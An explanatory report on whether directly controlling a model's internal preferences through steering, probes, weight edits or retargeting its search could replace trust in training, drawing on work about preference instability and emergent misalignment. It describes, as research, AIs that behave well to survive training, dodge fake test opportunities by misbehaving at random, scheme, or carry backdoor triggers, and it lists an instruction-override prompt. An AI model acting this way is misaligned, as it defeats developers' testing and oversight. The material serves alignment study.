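# Can direct control of a model's internal preferences replace trust in training?

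## What preferences, training outcomes and direct control mean

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies turn these models into assistants and agents, which show regular tendencies. They refuse some requests, and when offered two tasks, they pick certain kinds far more often than chance would explain. Developers create these tendencies through training, then judge the result mostly by testing the model and reading its output.

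Some researchers think preferences learned in training are too unstable to rely on. They think safety should come from finding the internal representations behind a model's choices and setting them directly. Direct control, short for explicit mechanistic control, means changing a model's preferences by acting on an identified internal representation or component.

### How training produces a model

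A network's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's predictions of the next token in books, web pages, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text this well takes more than grammar. For example, suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months. To continue the story well, a network needs some working model of what the man wants. The base model produced by pretraining can therefore write as a great many characters. A persona is whichever character a model is enacting at the time.

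Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model behaves. Fine-tuning on examples teaches the model to imitate sample answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training mainly refines one persona, the helpful Assistant, which users then meet by default, but they are unsure how complete this account is.

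All of these stages score the network's outputs, and none specifies the computation that should produce them. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on neural network internals.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training strengthens whatever internal patterns caused the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing test cases and for a good mark from an automated grader. A model that aims at reward itself will write code that scores well. So will a model with an unrelated long-term aim, if scoring well helps it survive into deployment, and so will a model with a collection of habits, each suited to one kind of exercise. Training reinforces all three because the reward depends only on the code. If the scoring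 is flawed, for example because a test case is wrong, a model that does what its developers intended may even earn less than one that exploits the flaw. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training but lead to radically different results in deployment. These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and the original essay concedes that real training never fully optimises behaviour, so habits from pretraining persist and motives that score slightly worse may persist too.

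Alignment researchers distinguish two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal to instil. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the goal its developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced both terms in a narrower sense, for systems that internally search for whatever scores well on some objective. The paper illustrates the inner problem with an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. This is a failure of inner alignment because the reward was correct. Direct control is a proposal for the inner problem only,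 because an engineer who could set a model's goal at will would still have to decide what that goal should be.

A model's training outcome is the set of dispositions it has after training. Developers learn about these dispositions mainly by testing the model.

### Measuring a preference

In this report, a preference is a model's regular tendency to choose one option over another. Researchers measure it by making the model choose. The word implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

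Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a procedure that others have since adopted. They showed a model two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. Because wording and position can sway the answer, they sampled repeatedly and swapped the order of the options. Each pair then yields a frequency instead of a single answer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a version closer to actual behavior, in which the model chose which task to complete.

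A utility is a number fitted to each option so that differences between the numbers predict the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an option as varying from one query to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

The numerator is the difference between the two mean utilities, and the denominator is the combined spread of the two utilities. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts this ratio into a probability, and a ratio of zero gives a probability of one half.

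As an invented example, suppose debugging a program has mean utility 1.0 and spread 0.6, and writing a limerick has mean 0.4 and spread 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the chance of choosing debugging is Φ(0.6), about 73%. Doubling both spreads lowers the ratio of the difference to the combined spread to 0.3 and the chance to about 62%, although the means stay the same. Adding 10 to every mean would change no prediction, so a utility of 1.0 has meaning only in comparison with the other options in the same fit.

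In practice, the researcher starts with the frequencies and searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce them. Countless combinations would fit a single pair, but with many pairs, each option's mean and spread must fit all of its comparisons at once. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and queried each pair ten times. Mazeika and colleagues queried fewer pairs by choosing the most informative ones as they went along.

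How well utilities fit a model's choices also shows how consistent those choices are. If a model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no three utilities can reproduce the pattern. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that such cycles were rarer in larger models, with a probability below 1% in the largest.

Even utilities that predict a model's choices well may not motivate its other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and in every one they predicted held-out choices with more than 85% accuracy. The experimenters then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. If utilities acted as motives across the board, models should produce better work for high-utility outcomes than for low-utility ones, but the paper reports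 a "utility-behavior gap". Fitted utilities also depend on the persona. When Gilg and colleagues prompted a model to play an evil character, its utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the same model's default Assistant (r = −0.15).

### Reading and changing the internals

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and word position, it computes a long list of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer takes this list and adds its own contribution, so the activation at layer 20 is the token's initial encoding plus the contributions of the first 20 layers. Because the activation is a sum, an experimenter can add to it too.

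A direction is a fixed vector in a model's activation space that researchers think represents a concept or disposition. To find one for refusal, for example, they subtract the model's average activation on prompts it answers from its average on prompts it refuses. They then measure how strongly the disposition is present by how far a new activation extends along that direction. Treating a concept or disposition as a single direction is a working approximation. Barez and colleagues list cases that no single direction captures, and they warn that a direction that works may be only one of several ways the network encodes the same thing.

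A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some property. Gilg and colleagues fitted one to predict the utility of a task, and call its weights the preference vector. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about utility, but not that later layers use it. Testing whether they do requires intervening on the activations.

The simplest intervention is steering, which changes activations while the model runs:

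new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an activation is (3, 4) and the direction of interest is (1, 0). Adding the direction at strength 2 gives (5, 4). Adding it at strength −3 gives (0, 4), which removes the disposition and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Steering also includes limiting an activation along a direction instead of adding a fixed amount. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that abandons sound advice as soon as the patient objects. The steering vector comes from contrasting statements of standing firm with statements of giving in, and the operator adds it at every step of the reply. Steering doesn't change the weights, so switching it off restores the original model.

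Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to know in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for inaccurate reconstruction and for using too many features at once. People or other models then work out what each feature responds to. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to a model's activations brought out the corresponding behaviour in the Assistant.

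A weight edit is a permanent change to a finished model's parameters, computed without ordinary training. One well-known method, ROME, adds noise to the input, then restores the clean activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the original answer. It then makes a small correction to one matrix in that layer. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a model gives out an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger phrase appears, and the edit stops it from doing so. For both edits and steering, any change in behaviour outside the target is a side effect.

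Direct control and training overlap more than these definitions suggest. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) freeze a model's weights, run causal tests to find components that push for or against a chosen preference, and alter the activations at a few of them. This is direct control by any reasonable standard, but an ordinary training algorithm learns the alterations from pairs of better and worse answers, as in preference optimisation. The difference is that this training adjusts only 256 to 16,384 numbers, which act on the activations, and leaves the model's billions of weights unchanged.

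### What "replace" can mean

The claim that direct control could replace training can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The source claim, the most ambitious, is that direct control could replace training as the source of a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues lean this way when they contrast "direct interventions on the internal utilities themselves" with merely training models to produce acceptable outputs. Establishing the claim would require setting a preference that training had not already supplied and showing that it governs the model's behavior well beyond the cases used to set it. The controllers of Zhang and colleagues do not fully meet that standard, because a training algorithm derives their content from preference data. Even a vector that needs no such training relies on representations built during pretraining.

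The evidence claim is that developers could keep instilling preferences by training, but base their trust in those preferences on the model's internals instead of its good behaviour in tests. As Barez and colleagues explain, a model can pass a test because the questions were in its training data, because a shortcut happens to work on them, or because it recognises the test and behaves differently elsewhere. An internal measurement is useful if it can distinguish between models that tests cannot. A probe that reliably read off a preference would support the evidence claim without changing the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists monitoring and auditing AI systems separately from controlling their behaviour.

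The repair claim is that direct control can correct what training gets wrong, while training remains the source of preferences and tests remain the main check. For example, Zhang and colleagues' controllers can also improve models already trained with DPO, a common form of preference optimisation. This is by far the easiest of the claims to support, but evidence for it gives little support to the source claim or the evidence claim. If a vector makes a trained assistant flatter users less, nearly all of the assistant's other preferences still come from training, and its developers would still rely on tests to find out whether the vector had worked.

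## How stable the preferences learned in training are

The case for direct control begins with the claim that the preferences models learn in training are too unstable to trust. A preference can look unstable for four reasons. The model may answer the same question differently on different tries (noise). Its choices may depend on the task it is working on at the time (context) or on the persona it is enacting. Finally, further training may change the preference itself.

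Random variation in a model's answers matters least for safety, because researchers can repeat a question and average the answers. Dependence on context or persona is more serious, because a model can pass a test in one setting and choose differently in another. Change under further training is the most serious, because it can make every earlier test out of date. Too much stability can also be dangerous if a bad preference resists correction.

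### The evidence for stability

The best-known evidence that models have steady preferences comes from the 23-model study by Mazeika and colleagues. Larger models showed fewer preference cycles and chose more decisively, and fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

Other experiments checked whether the fitted numbers behave as utilities should. An agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.5. The researchers fitted utilities to gambles from the models' choices and compared them with these averages. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an upcoming election. In free-form answers, such as naming the one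 painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of these steady preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives, and found the numbers at which two countries' utilities were equal. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, although no model in the study resisted such a change.

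The paper proposes "utility control" as a remedy, but its experiment used ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles sampled from US census data, and recorded how its members split on each pair of outcomes. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer A or B in the same proportions. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In free-form answers, the rate at which it picked its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

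Examples of choices were enough to change a broad set of preferences, which is, if anything, evidence for training. The procedure is not direct control, because it did not locate or act on a representation of utility. The result also shows that these preferences change easily, at least in a small model.

### Noise and preference cycles

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, a single answer will wrongly suggest that it prefers B 30% of the time, but the majority of 21 independent answers will do so only about 3% of the time.

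Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found that models' individual answers vary a lot but follow a steady overall pattern. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guess which emoji belonged with a tweet. Over five runs, the models answered more than half the questions inconsistently, even with randomness set low. The researchers then asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and scored the answers on ten dimensions of human values, such as power and self-direction. Each model's answers scattered around a fairly steady centre, and for 11 of 21 representative models the scatter was smaller than in any national group in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs.

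Averaging does not remove contradictions between choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for these contradictions by improving one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A (A+) to B. If it prefers B to A+ instead, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which produced 100 ladders of seven tiers. At the bottom of one ladder, a person feels "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes, and at the top the same person is happier than ever before. When choosing between two tiers of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

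The harder test compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, 20 times each. As the tiers improve, a coherent model should never choose the ladder option less often. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-tier sequences passed, with scores ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. In one example, from a web summary by MINT, the laboratory behind the test, the fixed alternative was saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the greatest human happiness over saving the alligator less often than it chose the second greatest.

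This is compatible with the cycle rate of under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported. They drew triples of outcomes at random, and most random triples are probably far apart in utility, while neighbouring tiers are close together. The ladder test's pass criterion is also odd. If the rate at which a model picks the ladder option drops from 90% to 85%, the whole sequence fails, although the model still prefers that option both times and no cycle exists. A model that never picks the ladder option passes, because its rate never falls. This may inflate the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the highest but came with unusually flat curves.

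In a further check, an option's tier helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back for 95.1% of the ladders. This suggests that models respond to how good an option is, but they don't order close options reliably.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Without step-by-step reasoning, 25.3% of sequences passed for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning raised all three scores, to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

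The paper also suggests that models are more incoherent where their training texts disagree, citing much worse results on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. The evidence is thin, since religion had one ladder, personal freedom had three, and life and species had four.

Choices about an AI's own situation matter more for safety, but the evidence that these choices are coherent is patchy. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, human oversight and similar matters, and found a statistically significant pattern in 23 of 48 combinations of model and trade-off category.

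### Context and persona

Robustness checks in this field have mostly changed the form of a question, for example by rewording it or swapping the order of the options. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead changed the task in which the question appeared. The model had to make a choice in order to finish writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

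In one experiment, researchers asked models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of statistical tests between pairs of contexts. To see whether other changes would have the same effect, the researchers tried two on Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording the questions produced significant differences in 10% of tests. Changing the temperature, which sets how random a model's word choices are, did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

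A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each of five contexts. The outcomes included deaths averted, sums of money, nuclear war and the shutdown of an AI. Their broad order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. However, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Five contexts make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to be counted. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9% showed a significant change.

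The intensity of preferences varied more across contexts than their order did. Utilities have no natural zero point, so their ratios are meaningless until one is chosen. Trhlik and colleagues set the outcome "no change" to zero in every context. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

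That figure compares the two most extreme of the five contexts, whereas the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why they shifted by a factor of 38 or more for the least stable 5% of pairs. Because the figure describes utilities rather than numbers of lives, it is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate. The most stable comparison is with a large sum of money, but even relative to $1 million or $100 million, the utility of saving a life varied by a factor of nearly two.

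Preferences were least stable in some of the areas that matter most for safety. Choices about world events such as nuclear war hardly changed between contexts, while choices about human life, animals and an AI's own survival changed considerably. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts. Most earlier studies used the neutral version, which was often an outlier, so their results do not represent models' average behavior across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences become more stable as models grow.

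A model might have one stable set of preferences but expect different readers to want different things. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a real change in preference with their experiment. The distinction matters little to anyone relying on a safety test, because the model makes a different choice either way.

Assigning a model a persona can change its choices far more than changing the context of a task does. For example, the evil character's utilities correlated negatively with those of the default Assistant. Post-training may reduce this variety by favouring one persona. In the ladder test, 10.1% of sequences passed for the base version of GLM-4.5, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained hybrid version. MINT takes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas, from which post-training selects. The comparison is a little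 uneven, because the researchers scored the base model from its word probabilities instead of its written answers. Persona dependence is a practical safety problem because a user can ask for a new character in a single sentence.

### Whether measured preferences drive behaviour

Unstable utilities would matter less if they had little effect on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a sponsored competition to test whether they affect the quality of a model's work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model did every task twice, once with funding promised for an outcome it ranked in the top third and once for an outcome it ranked in the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing the promises.

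Across 8,400 pairs, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

The judges could tell when work was better. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its work won 76.8% of comparisons against work done without that urging. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2%.

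When the sponsor's cause was harmful, however, the model's work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done for no stated cause. A promised consequence can therefore affect a model's work, perhaps when post-training has taught the model to avoid that kind of harm. The main result covers lives saved and policy proposals, and the study left out the latest frontier models because of their cost.

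Utilities do seem to predict some other behaviour. The same paper cites work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* found that a model's ranking of values sometimes predicted its behaviour in settings unrelated to safety. A shift in utilities could therefore change what a model recommends or refuses, even if the quality of its work stays the same.

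### Change under further training

Developers rarely stop after one round of post-training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how successive rounds affect a preference. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and used them to train three base models with seven to eight billion parameters.

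Every model began with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. Some were then trained with DPO, a common form of preference optimisation. Some were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Others were trained with both, in either order.

The researchers measured a model's leaning with an agreement score:

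agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with each group equally often. If 70% of the training examples reflect group 1 and the model scores 0.9, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. On questions whose meaning the training set had covered, amplification appeared in all three models and on every training path. It persisted when the researchers looked at the full spread of probabilities over the answers, so it is not fully explained by a model always giving its most probable answer, which would turn a 70% majority into near unanimity. Amplification largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering, though they still leaned towards the majority in their training data. On questions the training set had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction but by less.

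Whether later training could undo a preference depended on the training method. The team prepared 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced training set brought every version back to neutral. DPO on a balanced set left the versions close to where they started, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach neutral. When the training sequence included GRPO, some versions never returned to neutral, whatever the mixture of examples. This is probably because GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers, and a model that gives the same answer every time produces none.

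A model's current preference also says little about how firmly it holds. Liu and colleagues tried to push models towards the opposing group's answers in five ways:

- **Endorsement:** a prompt attributes the opposing answer to some source.
- **Override:** a prompt tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and give the opposing answer.
- **Steering:** the vector comes from the difference in activations between the two groups' answers.
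- **Update removal:** a weight edit scales back the changes from the last training stage.
- **Further fine-tuning:** the model trains on the opposing group's answers.

The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's favoured group that switch to the opposing group's answer. These are the rates for Llama-3.1-8B on paths with two stages of training:

| First preference | Final preference | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Update removal | Further fine-tuning |
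|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral | Republican | 2% | 10% | 16% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican | Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic | Republican | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |

The models in the top three rows all ended up Democratic, but how easily their answers could be flipped depended heavily on their history. An override prompt flipped 39% of answers in models that had started neutral and 14% in models that had been Democratic throughout. Steering flipped 30% and 8%. Acting on activations therefore did not reliably overcome an entrenched preference, which is a problem for direct control as well as for prompting. The last row is an exception, as steering flipped 23% of answers in models that had switched from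 Democratic to Republican.

Models that had switched sides were generally hard to move with prompts but easy to move by changing their weights. Removing the last update flipped answers at high rates, which is unsurprising because it restores much of the earlier model. Further fine-tuning gives better evidence that a reversed preference is fragile. On paths with three stages, it flipped 83% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 28% in models that had been Democratic throughout.

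Preferences can also spread unintentionally from one model to another. In one study, politically slanted models answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, covering general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up the slant in every case, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

The models are small and answer multiple-choice survey questions, and an opinion about policy is very different from an aim that an agent pursues over weeks. The experiments also created the preferences on purpose, with unusually one-sided data. They show what post-training can do to a preference, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

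*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published every training stage, using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other. The model's preference for safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included examples written for that purpose, and then fell during DPO. It changed little during reinforcement learning, possibly because the rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers. Part of these shifts may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, since the test often counted refusal as the safe response. Even so, a developer who last tested the model after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the decline.

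### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on many unrelated tasks. In the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). The model then recommended that AI enslave humanity, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively.

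According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On selected questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original, though this is not an estimate for ordinary conversation. The researchers also found the effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one each on finance, medicine and sport, gave a small Llama model similar rankings of values.

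This threatens safety more directly than a shift in fitted utilities does, because the model's behavior itself changed. The change also appeared where a developer would have had little reason to look. Someone who fine-tunes a model on code would naturally test its coding, and those tests could miss what the model now says about people.

What the model learned depended on the apparent purpose of the insecure code as well as its content. In an earlier version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers added a harmless reason for the code, such as a lesson on computer security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. How the behaviour spreads from one task to others remains unclear, and Betley and colleagues call for a science of alignment that can "predict when and why interventions may induce misaligned behaviour".

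## The argument for setting a model's goals directly

Training can leave a model with preferences that vary by task and persona, and later training can reverse them. Supporters of direct control see this as a reason to stop relying on training for a model's goals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour does not settle what a model's motives are, because models with different aims can behave identically in every test.
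2. A preference learned in training may change when conditions change.
3. Developers cannot safely test the conditions that matter most, in which a model could do catastrophic harm.
4. Developers should therefore find the goal inside the model and set it themselves.

The argument's point about motives comes from the behavioral selection model, and Hubinger and colleagues' door-seeking agent illustrates the point about new conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the point about untestable conditions in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), but he does not draw the argument's conclusion. Alignment researchers such as John Wentworth and Seth Herd do, and Wentworth defended it in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

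### Tests that developers cannot run

Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance of succeeding at rogue behaviour, such as escaping its developers' control. Developers who rely on the AI's motives for safety need it to turn such chances down. They cannot test this by giving it a real chance, because a failed test could be catastrophic. Good behaviour on safe inputs therefore has to carry over to dangerous ones the first time, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

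People can sometimes be confident about things they have not been able to test. They can trust that their best friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had a good opportunity, and the moon landing worked on the first try. This is harder with AI, because its work may be too complicated for people to judge and its inner workings are opaque. An AI may also behave well to win trust. Some situations, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer, cannot be tested yet. More capable AIs can also be safely tested in fewer ways, since one that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on most computer networks.

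Developers could instead offer the AI a fake opportunity to misbehave, but a capable AI may spot the fake. An AI that can't spot it may still be able to gamble. Carlsmith imagines an AI that expects to see one fake opportunity and then a million real ones. If it misbehaves at random 0.1% of the time, it has a 99.9% chance of passing the test, and it will then misbehave about a thousand times in deployment.

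Carlsmith distinguishes read access, which means knowing an AI's motives without inferring them from its behaviour, from write access, which means directly determining the criteria by which the AI judges its options. With full write access, developers would only have to choose safe motives. He assumes that write access requires read access but not the reverse, since developers might discover that a model was scheming and still be unable to stop it. Read access would be enough to support the evidence claim, but the source claim needs write access. Carlsmith thinks developers have neither for today's models, and that plans for getting them depend on breakthroughs or on help from AI.

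### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" proposes setting an AI's goal directly. The plan applies to an AI that contains a search process, meaning a part that takes a goal, considers possible plans and picks one that achieves it. A satnav's route-finding procedure is a simple example. It works for any address, so the driver can change the destination just by typing in a different one.

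Wentworth would do something similar to an AI in three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the intended goal, such as what the user wants.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve that concept.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds learning about the same world will form many of the same concepts. If so, an AI will have some internal counterpart to "what the user wants". The second is that training will produce a general-purpose search process that can accept different goals.

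Wentworth argues that if both are true, the plan "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem" because developers set the goal themselves, though the outer alignment problem remains.

He also lists complications. Developers would probably have to compose the goal in the AI's internal language, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". Developers would also have to repeat the retargeting during training, before a half-formed search could settle on a bad goal. He doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

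Wentworth finds some comfort in the possibility that his assumptions are false, because an AI without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. This is the weakest part of his case, since a system of many specialised skills could do serious damage without storing its goal in one place.

### Whether there is a search to retarget

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections, and Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on them.

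Shah doubted that the AI systems people worry about will contain a retargetable search. Searching is slow, and a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its success depends mostly on proposing good ones to compare. Changing the goal used in the comparison would not change which plans the model proposes.

The two then discussed A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding short routes. For each point n that it might visit, the program calculates

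f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance from the start to that point, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left, known as a heuristic. The program explores the points with the lowest totals first, so a good heuristic saves it from exploring most of the map. Shah argued that heuristics are specific to a goal. Anyone who changed the goal would have to change the heuristic too, and it is unclear how they would do that inside a trained network.

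Wentworth replied that a program can produce its own heuristics by simplifying the problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as an estimate of the route's length. If the exit is 3 squares east and 4 squares north, the estimate is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If someone moves the exit to 6 squares east and 8 north, the same formula gives 10, and the program has nothing to relearn. Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to use many heuristics like this, which depend on the environment but not on the goal.

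Another commenter offered a counterexample from chess. The chess program Stockfish combines search with highly specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone pointed its search at a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some moment in the game, those methods would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good methods for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process. By the same logic, an AI retargeted to human values might lose out to AIs that had kept their original goals.

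Commenters in the thread replied that AIs as specialised as Stockfish do not pose most of the risk. They added that developers with such good tools could probably retarget every AI that mattered, and those AIs could then pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough.

The maze and chess examples differ in how much of a system's skill serves only one goal. Language-model agents resemble the maze program in that their skills serve many goals, since the same model will debug software or plan a holiday depending on the prompt. This does not mean that they keep the current goal in one place, where an engineer could overwrite it.

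Shah and Wentworth came closer to agreement on what such a place might look like. If an AI uses search only as a tool, another part of it decides what to search for, and Shah asked whether developers were supposed to remove that part. Wentworth answered that they should replace only the goal of the outermost search. For example, an agent organising a conference might search for a venue and, within that search, for the cheapest way to pay a deposit. Developers would change the overall goal and leave these nested searches alone. Shah accepted that training could produce such a design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it, though he still expected search to play a smaller role in real systems. A 2023 experiment on a maze-solving network, described in the next section, tried a simple form of retargeting.

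Shah also objected that the plan is useless without excellent tools. He contrasted it with debate, a proposed safety method in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. Even a crude tool that showed which neurons were active would help in debate, because one AI could point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting needs a better tool, because an engineer has to identify both the concept and the search before changing anything. Wentworth did not answer this objection in the thread. Another commenter suggested a partial answer, that if a tool could detect a bad goal but not change it, developers could still use it to decide when to restart training.

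### Selecting goals from what a model has learned

Herd places Wentworth's plan in a family of approaches he calls "goals selected from learned knowledge". In reinforcement learning, developers try to build a goal by rewarding examples of good behaviour. Herd would instead let a system learn about the world by any method, then pause the learning and choose one of the concepts it has formed as its goal.

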